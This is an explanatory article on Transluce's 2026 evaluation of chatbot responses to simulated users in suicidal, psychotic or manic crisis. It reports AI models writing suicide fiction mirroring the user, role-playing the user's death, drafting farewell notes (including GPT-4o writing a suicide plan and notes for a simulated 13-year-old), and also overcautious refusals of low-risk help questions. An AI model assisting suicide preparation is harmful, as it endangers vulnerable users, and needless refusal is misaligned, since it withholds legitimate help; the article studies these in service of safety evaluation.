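# How chatbots handle indirect suicide-related requests: Transluce's 2026 crisis evaluation

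## The study and what a reader needs to know first

Many AI chatbots that refuse an open request for help with suicide will still do a task that may serve the same end, such as writing a story whose details suggest it is about the user's own suicide. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, reported this on 31 August 2026 in an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. In its tests, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still write such stories. In a few cases, they also gave practical help with preparing for death, for example with farewell notes to loved ones.

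A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The online directory Find A Helpline lists services in other countries.

Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes as well as fiction, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's own summary makes a narrower claim about the notes and is safer to rely on. Both accounts give the same explanation for the problem. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models are poor at noticing distress behind a practical request, "and they'll still help with the task."

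Mpathic, a Seattle company, saw the same pattern as Transluce when it tested six major models on clinician-led benchmarks in May 2026. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but did worse when signs of risk were subtle or built up over a long conversation.

### Transluce and its evaluation

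Transluce was founded in October 2024, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, the Singapore Conference on AI's profile of the lab's chief executive. Steinhardt teaches statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and founded the lab with Schwettmann and others. In their launch letter, the founders described an independent lab that would build open tools for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. Transluce takes donations, and the founders argued in *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, that donor money keeps the lab aligned with that mission.

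The evaluation covers 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. A variant is one model in one configuration, so one model can account for several variants. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Transluce used language models, not real people in crisis, to play users with written profiles in more than 50,000 conversations with the chatbots. Other language models scored the transcripts.

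Transluce scored models on 14 behaviours relevant to suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania. Half have a well-understood effect on a person in crisis. The other half, including writing fiction about suicide, are grey-area behaviours whose effect clinicians have not established. The headline result, that models still write such fiction, is therefore a finding about how often they do it. There is much less evidence about whether it causes harm.

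The newest models did much better than older ones, at least when the signs of crisis were plain. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2024 and 2025. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, the programming interface that developers use, because their makers no longer offer them in the consumer apps. ChatGPT had different safeguards around GPT-4o in 2024, so the model may have behaved differently there.

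Three of the developers whose models were tested also helped with the study. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access so that it could compare the API with the apps. Transluce has published a template of its legal agreements with them, a disclosure of the conditions it worked under, and a dataset of the transcripts and scores. Outsiders can therefore check much of the scoring, but it is harder for them to check whether the simulated users resemble real ones, because the companies keep the underlying chats.

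### Explicit and indirect requests

In an explicit request, the user states a wish to die or openly asks for help with suicide. In an indirect request, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a letter or a story, that could be used in a suicide, but does not say so.

A user who writes that she wants to die is being explicit, and a model can recognise this from the message alone. A user might instead ask for help with a letter telling her brother how much he has meant to her. People write such letters before weddings and long moves abroad, and a chatbot that answered every such request with a helpline number would be useless and slightly insulting. But if the user said an hour earlier that she could see no future for herself, the letter may be a goodbye, even though the request is worded the same way.

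OpenAI described the problem in much the same way in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), writing that a request that looks ordinary or ambiguous alone can mean something very different alongside earlier signs of distress. It aimed to connect such signals "without overreacting in ordinary conversations." The two parts of that aim conflict, because a model that treats more letter requests as possible signs of risk will recognize more farewell letters but also overreact to more requests for thank-you notes.

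Some users who make indirect requests disguise what they want to get past a model's safeguards. Others simply ask for a letter or a poem and see no reason to explain why. The definition covers both because it depends on what the message leaves out, not on the user's motive.

Clinicians' terms for how close a person is to suicide do not correspond to how openly the person speaks. In *Suicidal Behavior*, written for the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, the physician Christine Moutier defines suicidal ideation as the process of thinking about, considering or planning suicide. *Suicidal Ideation*, a clinical overview, describes a range from a general desire to die, with no method or plan, to a detailed plan and a determined intent to act. Most people who have such thoughts do not act on them. According to 2021 figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited in the overview,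 12.3 million adults had suicidal thoughts, 3.5 million made a plan, 1.7 million attempted suicide, and 48,183 people died by suicide. About seven adults had suicidal thoughts for every one who made an attempt.

Preparatory behaviour means acts that prepare for a suicide attempt or for one's own death. Moutier classes it with attempts as suicidal behaviour, not as suicidal thought. The Scottish health board NHS Fife also lists writing a suicide note and giving away valuables under behaviour in its glossary. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) order the stages as passive ideation (wishing to be dead without meaning to act), active ideation, planning, intent, preparatory behaviour and attempt. They add that someone can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation.

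On that ordering, the more alarming message can come from the user at the earlier stage. A user who writes that he wishes he were dead has expressed passive ideation. A user who asks for help with a farewell letter and never mentions dying may already be engaged in preparatory behaviour, one stage short of an attempt, though he may also just be moving abroad. A model that relies on wording alone will treat the first message as the emergency and help with the letter without recognising the possible risk. Fiction is harder to place, because a person can write about suicide at any of these stages or at none of them.

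### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

A developer starts by pretraining a language model, which means training it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, including a goodbye letter, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Further training for helpfulness, on examples of good replies and ratings of the model's own attempts, turns it into an assistant. Refusal training then uses examples or rewards to teach it to decline harmful requests. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved toward a variant it calls safe completion. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes this as training the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a partial answer. Finally, the developer puts the model into an app with safeguards of its own. Anthropic's app has a classifier,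 a program that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggers a crisis banner with helpline details beside the model's reply. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would begin sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked.

Saltz and Leibowicz sort this work into three layers. Training belongs to the model layer, banners and screen design to the product layer, and the company's rules and its human and automated reviews to the policy layer. One layer can fail while another works. For example, a user might receive a farewell note from the model and a helpline number from the app around it. This is also why Transluce wanted access to the apps. Most evaluators test models through the API, which lacks the app's safeguards, but most people in crisis never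 use an API.

### How many people this concerns

OpenAI published the most widely quoted estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. The company estimated that, each week, around 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users explicitly show signs in their conversations that they may be planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the total at 1.2 million people a week.

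The user base has grown since then. Press.pl's *OpenAI*, an item on a Polish media-industry site, reported in autumn 2026 that OpenAI now puts it at about 1.2 billion people a week. If the share were unchanged, that would mean 1.8 million people. But the percentage is a year old, and OpenAI warned when releasing it that its estimates might change materially as its methods matured and its users' behaviour changed.

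Some of these people tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but hid them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. They also cite fear of involuntary hospitalisation as one reason people avoid telling professionals about suicidal thoughts.

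The estimate is uncertain because, as OpenAI has explained, these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement change the total a lot. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users had such a conversation in a week, and that a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. (These error rates are invented for illustration; OpenAI has said only that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.) Reporting the raw count of flags would overstate the problem more than sevenfold, but a detector made strict enough to avoid this would miss more people.

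Definitions matter at least as much. The medical information service epocrates summarised an assessment of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations. The same classifier put the share of those conversations about mental health in general at 0.21% under a strict definition and 4.90% under a loose one. The strict definition required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, while the loose one counted any conversation with mental health content.

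OpenAI's 0.15% is similarly strict because it counts people whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent. Its separate figure for messages, 0.05%, also covers implicit indicators and ideation, but can't be converted into a number of people. Someone who asked ChatGPT only for help with a letter, and never said what it was for, would not be counted in the 1.2 million.

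## How the study simulates users in crisis and scores replies

Testing chatbots on suicidal people would put those people at risk, so Transluce had language models play the users. Unlike a real person's conversation, a simulated one can be repeated with the same troubles on different models. Transluce used this to compare developers, configurations, and older models with newer ones.

### The simulated users

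Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult edge cases.

Testing with difficult cases helps find failures, but it makes the resulting rates hard to apply to the public. For example, if a chatbot responds badly to 1% of easy users and 20% of difficult ones (invented numbers), it fails 10.5% of the time when half of the test users are difficult. If only one in twenty real users is difficult, it fails them about 2% of the time. A 10% rate in Transluce's results therefore doesn't mean that one in ten people in crisis gets a bad reply. Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable because every chatbot faces the same users, but a ranking could still change under a different mix if one chatbot is better with easy users and another with difficult ones.

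Language models also don't naturally type like distressed people. Spring Health, a New York mental health company, found this while building VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that their early simulated users wrote grammatical replies of several paragraphs, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks. The team told the simulated users to match the style of their profiles and to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many then quit in apparent frustration.

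Belli and colleagues also worried that a model given a user's race or name might portray that user as a stereotype, so they left race out of the profiles and withheld the names from the model.

Transluce could correct its simulated users using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic drew from their own users' chats. Few outside evaluators get such data. Transluce has released a dataset, MHUsage, that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. But the data cover the users of only two products, and Transluce ran its simulated users against models from eight developers. If people write differently to DeepSeek's or Meta's chatbots, the simulated users won't reflect that.

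### The conversations and their sampling error

The 50,000 conversations contain more than a million messages, so an average conversation has about 20, or ten from each side. That is long enough for a user to say early on that she has lost hope and ask for a letter several messages later, which a test made of single prompts can't reproduce. It is still short compared with months of confiding in a chatbot. VERA-MH has a similar limit, since its conversations run to at most 30 turns and include no memory of earlier ones.

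Transluce spread the 50,000 conversations over 77 model variants and 157 users, which make 12,089 possible pairings. If Transluce had divided them evenly, each pairing would have had only about four conversations, and each variant about 650.

The standard error measures how precise a rate is. The usual formula is sqrt(p(1−p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of independent observations. For a rate of 10% and 650 conversations, this gives 1.2 percentage points. But four conversations with the same simulated user are not independent. If the user's profile makes the danger hard to spot, the same model will probably miss it repeatedly. In the extreme case, the repeats add no information, n falls to 157, and the standard error doubles to 2.4 points.

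The truth is probably between the two. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between repeats. The table illustrates this for a rate of 10%, assuming an even split, and Transluce's actual margins may differ.

| How alike repeat conversations with one user are | Effective n | Standard error | 95% interval |
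|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 650 | 1.2 points | 7.7% to 12.3% |
| Partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 253 | 1.9 points | 6.3% to 13.7% |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 157 | 2.4 points | 5.3% to 14.7% |

Some behaviours may have wider margins of error than these. The users cover three conditions, and a behaviour such as reinforcing mania is mainly relevant to manic users. If only a third of the profiles counted towards a rate, n could be as low as 52 and the standard error as high as 4.2 points.

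Transluce reports that recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but its evaluation could have missed rare failures. A model that never showed a behaviour in 650 independent conversations could still have a true rate of up to about 0.5%, by the standard 95% bound of 3/n. With 157 independent users, the bound is 1.9%.

Testing every model with the same simulated users partly offsets this uncertainty. Suppose two variants each have a rate with a standard error of 2.4 points. If their results were unrelated, the difference between them would have a standard error of 3.4 points, and a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. But the same users tend to be difficult for both variants. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.4 points, and the same gap is just statistically significant at the 5% level.

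The improvement in how models handle delusions and mania is far too large for sampling error to matter, since even the worst of the newest models was about 33 points below the best of the three older ones. Sampling error matters more when choosing between two recent models a few points apart.

### Judges and behaviours

An automated judge reads each completed conversation and scores it against a written rubric. The study turns these scores into rates, so if a judge finds a behaviour in 65 of a variant's 650 conversations, the rate is 10%. Such a rate counts a conversation with one lapse the same as a conversation with many.

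VERA-MH shows in detail how such a judge can work. Belli and colleagues first gave their judge the whole rubric at once, but they couldn't tell how it arrived at its ratings. They now ask it up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. The questions cover five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of what an AI can do. Within each dimension, questions about the most serious failures come first, and the first failure found determines the rating. The possible ratings are best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm and not relevant.

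Transluce scores 14 separate behaviours, which it defined and validated with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts. Their organisations include the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line, a US service that counsels people by text message. Transluce found mixed replies, which offer support but also supply the material asked for. With separate scores, such a reply can count under both a helpful and a harmful behaviour, while a single overall grade would hide the mix.

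Transluce calls seven of the behaviours clinically validated, meaning their effect is well understood, so it is clear whether a higher or lower rate is better. For example, a model that endorses suicide in 2% of conversations is safer in that respect than one that does so in 10%, at least with these users.

Readers can't tell whether a lower rate is better for the seven grey-area behaviours, which Transluce calls exploratory. If a model writes fiction about suicide in 10% of conversations, a clinician can't say whether 2%, or even zero, would be better for users. Some of the stories might give a person a way to talk about what they feel, while others might serve as a rehearsal for suicide.

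Transluce also selected the exploratory behaviours differently, identifying them during the evaluation. Researchers are more likely to notice and list a behaviour that keeps turning up in the transcripts, which may partly explain why so many of the remaining problems in recent models fall into the grey area. This doesn't make the rates wrong, but seven behaviours chosen this way aren't a fair sample of everything a chatbot might do that clinicians haven't studied.

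### Do the judges agree with clinicians?

Transluce checked its simulated users and judges with human labelling, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data about real traffic, and describes these checks in its interactive report. The closest outside evidence on how well the general approach works comes from VERA-MH.

Bentley (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared VERA-MH's judge with human experts on 90 simulated conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The study used an earlier version of the test with ten user profiles, compared with 100 in the current version. Six licensed clinicians from Spring Health rated the conversations, with three clinicians per conversation, without knowing which chatbot was involved.

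The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three clinicians' alpha was 0.77, above the 0.70 threshold Bentley had set for reliable agreement. All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases (90 conversations times five dimensions), and two of the three agreed in all but one of the remaining cases.

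The automated judge scored 0.81 for agreement with the clinicians' consensus. This figure isn't directly comparable with the clinicians' agreement with one another, because a consensus of three people smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than any one of them. The judge therefore seems about as consistent with the group as a trained clinician would be, rather than better. Belli and colleagues also found that ratings were stable across four language models used as judges, with agreement of 0.78 between them.

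This is good evidence that an automated judge can apply a clear rubric, but weaker evidence that the rubric is right, because all six clinicians worked for the company that developed it and had trained on it beforehand. The result also may not carry over to Transluce's grey-area behaviours, which require interpretation. Any judge can see that a model has written a story about suicide, but two careful clinicians might well disagree about whether the details point to the user's own death.

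*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, found weaker agreement in a broader test. It used an automated judge on 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, covering topics from learning to privacy. The majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.667. These two figures imply that guessing alone would have produced agreement about half the time.

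Errors on that scale would matter a great deal for rare behaviours, but their effect depends on whether the judge flags harmless conversations or misses harmful ones. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless conversations would report a rate of about 5% even for a perfect model. Transluce's judges found almost no cases of recent models endorsing suicide, so they can't have wrongly flagged many conversations for that behaviour, though they could have missed some real cases.

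### Do the simulated users resemble real people?

The study will mislead if its simulated users are unlike people in a real crisis, even if the judge scores every transcript correctly. Bentley also asked the clinicians to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how realistic the users were as people with mental health concerns and how realistically they communicated. The results were mixed, both on realism and on whether the users conveyed the level of suicide risk, and the openness about it, that their profiles called for.

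The second problem is more serious for indirect requests. If a profile describes a man who hides his plans, but the language model playing him keeps hinting at them, the chatbot gets an easier test than the designers intended. The resulting rate is then a poor measure of how the chatbot handles people who do hide their plans.

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University reported a related weakness in *The Average Patient*. They had 17 language models answer psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared the answers with those of real people who had the same total score. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression and scores each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two real people who score 18 can have very different symptoms. One might sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while another feels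 worthless and can't concentrate.

Across the questionnaires, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same totals. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, they reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, compared with 47% to 62% for real people. They also reported more severe symptoms than instructed. When the researchers told the models to be mildly depressed, the median total was 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

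People are better at this kind of pretence than the models. The researchers used data from an earlier study in which uninjured students pretended to be injured to get a tuition deduction. These students answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same totals. No model playing an injured student did so more than 0.37 times as often. The gap is wide, though the student groups were small, with 39 pretenders and 69 injured students.

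The paper offers an explanation based on information theory. Write Π for the profile, X for the full set of answers and X<sub>k</sub> for the answer to question k. The variety in the answers, measured as entropy H, has an upper limit:

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ<sub>k</sub> H(X<sub>k</sub> | Π)

The first term on the right is the information the profile provides about the answers. The second is the randomness left in each answer once the profile is fixed. Language models tend to give nearly the same answer to the same question, so the second term is small and most of the variety has to come from the profile. A profile that only names one of four levels of severity can provide at most two bits of information.

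By the same calculation, 157 equally used profiles could supply up to log<sub>2</sub> 157, or about 7.3 bits, enough to make every user different, but only if the model acts on the differences between profiles. The researchers also tried a published set of 400 client descriptions, and the simulated patients still varied less than real people. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. In interviews, giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms and having it put that pattern into words helped most, restoring half to two thirds of the missing variation.

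The experiments used questionnaires and clinical interviews, and chats with someone in crisis may go differently. Transluce also took some precautions that should help, writing many unusual profiles and adjusting its simulated users with patterns from real chats. Still, if those users tend to show every sign of distress at once, they give the chatbots more to notice than a real person might. The results would then make all the models look better than they are. They would also understate the differences between models, because a chatbot that is unusually good at noticing a single faint sign would rarely get to use that skill.

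Only clinical evidence or records of real cases can show whether a reply does harm. Making the simulated users more realistic would not change this, because no real person is in these conversations to get better or worse. When a simulated user thanks the chatbot for a farewell letter and signs off calmly, it is only generating text, so its response doesn't show how the letter would affect a real person.

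### What outsiders can check, and who paid

The SimMH-Chat dataset contains the transcripts, user profiles, rubrics and more than a million judging results. Anyone who thinks a judge was too lenient can read the conversation or run a different judge on it. Outsiders can check how realistic the simulated users are only against MHUsage, and they have to trust that OpenAI and Anthropic searched their chats well and summarised them fairly.

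Employees of both companies also donated to Transluce. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, unrestricted personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. The companies themselves gave nothing, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations as of that update. The policy rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control. It also bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems.

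These rules are reasonable, but well over a third of the lab's income came from people who worked at two of the companies it was grading. The lab could care what those donors think even if they have no editorial control.

Transluce's disclosure of its working conditions follows AEF-1, a December 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

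In a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers with them. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a co-author of the Transluce report who had earlier consulted for OpenAI. OpenAI lists this co-author as a contributor to its documentation for GPT-4o, one of the models in the evaluation.

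GPT-4o was among the worst performers, so the results don't suggest that anyone treated it leniently. But OpenAI has long since moved on to newer models, and it has little reason to object to a report in which the old model does badly and the new ones do well. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard doesn't address the hope of future access. That objection applies fairly strongly to Transluce, because the most distinctive parts of its study depended on data and access that the developers could decline to give next time.

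None of this is evidence that the scores are wrong, and the open transcripts are a better safeguard than any disclosure form. But they only let outsiders re-score conversations that Transluce chose to simulate. Schwettmann told Axios that Transluce plans to open-source its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which would let critics design their own simulated users.

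## Which indirect requests the models carried out

Recent models did well in Transluce's tests when a simulated user was plainly in crisis. They almost never endorsed suicide, and they steered users towards human support much more often than older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems began when the model treated the user's situation as a practical task and helped with it. These tasks aren't equally worrying, and models helped with some much more readily than others.

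### Stories and poems about the user's own death

A request for a story or poem in which someone dies by suicide is unremarkable on its own, since novelists and songwriters have always written about suicide. The sign of risk is a resemblance between the character and the user. For example, a man might mention over several messages that he has lost his job, lives with his sister and no longer sees the point of anything, then ask for a story about an unemployed man who lives with his sister and decides to die. That resemblance is a good reason to ask him how he is.

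Transluce found that recent models still wrote such pieces. This is a grey-area behaviour, so a high rate isn't automatically a bad result.

The rate also doesn't measure how often a more cautious model would refuse harmless requests. Transluce simulated users in crisis, so a character who resembled the user was likely to be a real warning sign. Among the public, most people who ask for a bleak story are presumably just writing fiction. A model that refused to write any story about suicide would have a perfect rate of zero on this behaviour. It would also turn away crime novelists, but a test made up of users in crisis can't detect that.

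Schwettmann came across a real example during the study. She told Axios that a friend had shared their own suicide fiction, which Claude had been writing, and that it included Claude's prediction of how Schwettmann might react. A real acquaintance in the text is a much stronger hint than a character with the same job, yet Claude kept writing. The anecdote doesn't show that the friend was in danger or that the writing did any harm. A person might write such fiction to frighten themselves out of the idea, or because it is the only way they can bear to talk about it.

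### Role-play of self-harm or death

In role-play, the user and the model act out a scene message by message. The user might play someone about to die and cast the model as a friend or as someone waiting in the afterlife. Transluce groups role-play with creative writing, as a less clear-cut behaviour that newer models still sometimes handle badly. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, which covers the evaluation, reports that models frequently went along with role-play about the user's own death or self-harm and often treated it as just a writing task.

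The signs of risk in role-play are the same as in fiction, but they are harder to read because the user speaks in the first person. In the middle of a scene, "I can't do this any more" could be the character's line or the user's own. Role-play also lacks the distance a user can have when reading a finished story, because the chatbot addresses the user directly in every reply and the scene continues for as long as the user wants.

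Role-play is also hard to score. If the model's character agrees with the user's character that death is the right choice, a judge could count this as endorsing suicide, which recent models almost never did, or as role-play, which they were still willing to do. The low rate of endorsement therefore depends partly on how the rubrics treat words spoken in character. A sceptic could rescore the role-play conversations in the published transcripts under a stricter rule.

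### Farewell notes and other practical preparation

A user may ask for help drafting a letter to people she loves, or for help making one she has already written sound less stiff. Signs of risk can appear earlier in the conversation or in the letter itself, if it leaves instructions for when she won't be there.

Only a few instances of what Transluce calls instrumental support for death preparation remained among recent models, and these tended to involve practical tasks such as writing farewell notes to loved ones. Transluce's announcement describes creative writing, but not this kind of support, as a grey area. The distinction makes sense because writing a farewell note is a way of preparing for suicide, while a story about suicide may be unrelated to any plan.

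Requests for a simple will, a checklist for closing online accounts or an advert to find a dog a new home can also serve this purpose. People often have ordinary reasons for these tasks, so a single request is almost no evidence of suicide risk. Several in one evening, from a young user who has also talked about being a burden, should cause concern. Transluce's announcement gives only one example of preparation, the farewell note, so the evidence is clearest for that task.

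"Few instances" can mean either that the models seldom helped when asked or that users seldom asked, because Transluce's rates are shares of conversations. In an invented example, users ask for a farewell note in 20 of a model's 650 conversations, and the model helps in ten. The behaviour then appears in 1.5% of conversations, although the model helped half of the users who asked.

The share of requests that a model grants would be a useful second figure, but it would leave out the best outcome, since a model that responds well early in a conversation may prevent the request from coming up. Anyone with the published transcripts can calculate both figures. Until someone does, it is safe to conclude only that recent models seldom helped with farewell notes in these tests, not that they seldom agreed when a user asked.

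### Two findings that news coverage ran together

Transluce found that most models were willing to write fiction, but it did not find this for the other indirect requests. Axios listed farewell notes alongside fiction among the tasks that most models were too willing to help with, which a reader could easily shorten to "most models help users prepare for suicide", a claim Transluce did not make.

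People probably confuse writing fiction with helping with a farewell note because in both, the model treats a troubled person's request as a task to complete. But if a model wrote fiction in 40 conversations out of 100 and helped with a farewell note in one, it would be misleading to say that it "assisted with suicide-related tasks" in 41, because clinicians don't yet know how to judge the 40 that involved fiction.

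Models almost never endorse suicide, but this does not show that they are safe for suicidal users. A model can help write a farewell letter without saying anything in favour of dying.

### Differences between developers

Transluce's announcement describes the results on fiction and farewell notes for recent models as a group. Its interactive report has a table of rates for individual models, which is a better starting point for choosing between chatbots. Individual models could differ on these requests as much as the newest models do on delusions and mania.

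Jordan News reports that the Chinese models did worse overall, reinforcing delusional thinking more often and being less likely to direct users to real people for help. Neither result concerns fiction or farewell notes, and a model that handles delusions poorly might still be careful with a farewell note. Jordan News is also a shaky source for the details, since it attributes the 82% figure for older models to previous studies, when Transluce measured it in this one.

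### Replies that offer support and supply the material

According to Axios, Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviours increasingly appear in the same response. A model might urge the user to seek support and then write the story, help with the preparation or supply the narrative that feeds a delusion. International Business Times' *Chatbots Are Getting Better at Spotting Suicide Risk* (2026) also reports that many models expressed concern for a distressed user while helping to complete a potentially harmful task.

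Axios calls this an improvement, because older systems more often produced the harmful content with no safety message at all. That may sound like a generous reading, but simple arithmetic supports it. Let s be the share of conversations in which a model offers support, and m the share in which it supplies the material. The share with both, x, must lie within these limits:

max(0, s + m − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(s, m)

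The table applies this to two imaginary models.

| | Offers support (s) | Supplies the material (m) | Does both (x) | Supplies the material with no support (m − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 60% | 0% to 30% | 30% to 60% |
| Newer model | 90% | 40% | 30% to 40% | 0% to 10% |

The newer model improves on the older one by offering support more often and supplying the material less often. It still does both in the same conversation at least as often as the older model, because it offers support in nearly every conversation. Mixed replies would therefore become more common if developers have made faster progress in teaching models to express concern than in teaching them to withhold the material.

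These limits apply to whole conversations. If a model gives a helpline number in its third message and writes the story in its ninth, the conversation counts as having both, even though no single reply contains both. This may be worse than one reply that combines them, because by the ninth message the model is no longer expressing concern.

When a model writes a farewell letter and adds a helpline number, the user can ignore the number and still use the letter. The number helps only if she calls, which many people in her position avoid doing. If she doesn't call, she has exactly what a model with no safety training would have given her. If she does, the help comes from the number, which the model could have given her without the letter. A finished farewell letter is also a poor way to keep her reading until she reaches the number. The best argument for the mixed reply is that a user who gets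 nothing she asked for may close the app first, but the model could offer her something other than the letter.

Requests for fiction differ from other indirect requests because writing a dark story might help someone say what they feel. If it does, a model that writes the story, asks whether any of it is about them, and mentions a helpline may have done the right thing.

Mixed replies can also mislead anyone who tests chatbots without Transluce's separate scores. A test that only checks for crisis resources would pass a model that gives a helpline number and then writes a complete farewell letter.

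### Earlier tests with single questions

Before Transluce's evaluation, the best-known academic test of this kind was a 2025 study in the journal *Psychiatric Services*, led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND. His team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, collecting 9,000 responses in total. The chatbots generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions directly, but were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk.

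Some of the errors were overcautious. The technology news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT in particular was reluctant to directly answer questions about treatment and support, even low-risk ones such as where to find good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. In an Associated Press story carried by This Is Tucson, Ateev Mehrotra, a co-author and a professor at Brown University's school of public health, imagined risk-averse lawyers telling a company not to answer anything with the word "suicide" in it, and said, "that's not what we want." A chatbot with that rule would refuse to answer a person looking for help but would still write the farewell letter, because the request for the letter needn't contain the word.

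The study is now mostly of historical interest, since developers have replaced the models. It also couldn't have revealed the problem Transluce found, because each question stood alone, with no earlier conversation to give an innocent request a second meaning. McBain told 404 Media that companies should adopt tests based on clinicians' judgement, covering low to very high risk, and publish their results. Transluce's evaluation comes fairly close to this, except that an outside group had to run it.

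Mpathic's May 2026 benchmark used whole conversations. Axios reported that 50 licensed clinicians designed its 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. Its finding that models struggle with subtle signs of risk supports Transluce's account of why indirect requests succeed. The benchmark is less useful for deciding which requests succeed, because its main published finding is about recognising risk, not about requests for stories or letters.

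### Farewell letters for simulated 13-year-olds

*Fake Friend* (2025) drew more attention to farewell letters than any other test. It was published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns against online hate and disinformation. In the summer of 2025, the center's researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy interested in alcohol and drugs. They prepared 20 prompts for each and held conversations of up to two hours with GPT-4o, accepting some of its suggestions along the way.

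After 65 minutes, ChatGPT had written a suicide plan for the depressed girl, and after 72 minutes it had written farewell notes, one each for her parents, her siblings and her friends. The user had given her age as 13 and had already asked about self-harm and suicide for more than an hour. Her distress was obvious, unlike in the typical remaining failure Transluce describes, where a model doesn't connect an ordinary request with faint signs of distress.

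In the centre's tests, ChatGPT typically warned against risky activity and then gave detailed plans for it, according to an Associated Press story carried by TribLive. So mixed replies were already common in GPT-4o, at least with the centre's prompts, a year before Transluce reported that they were increasing.

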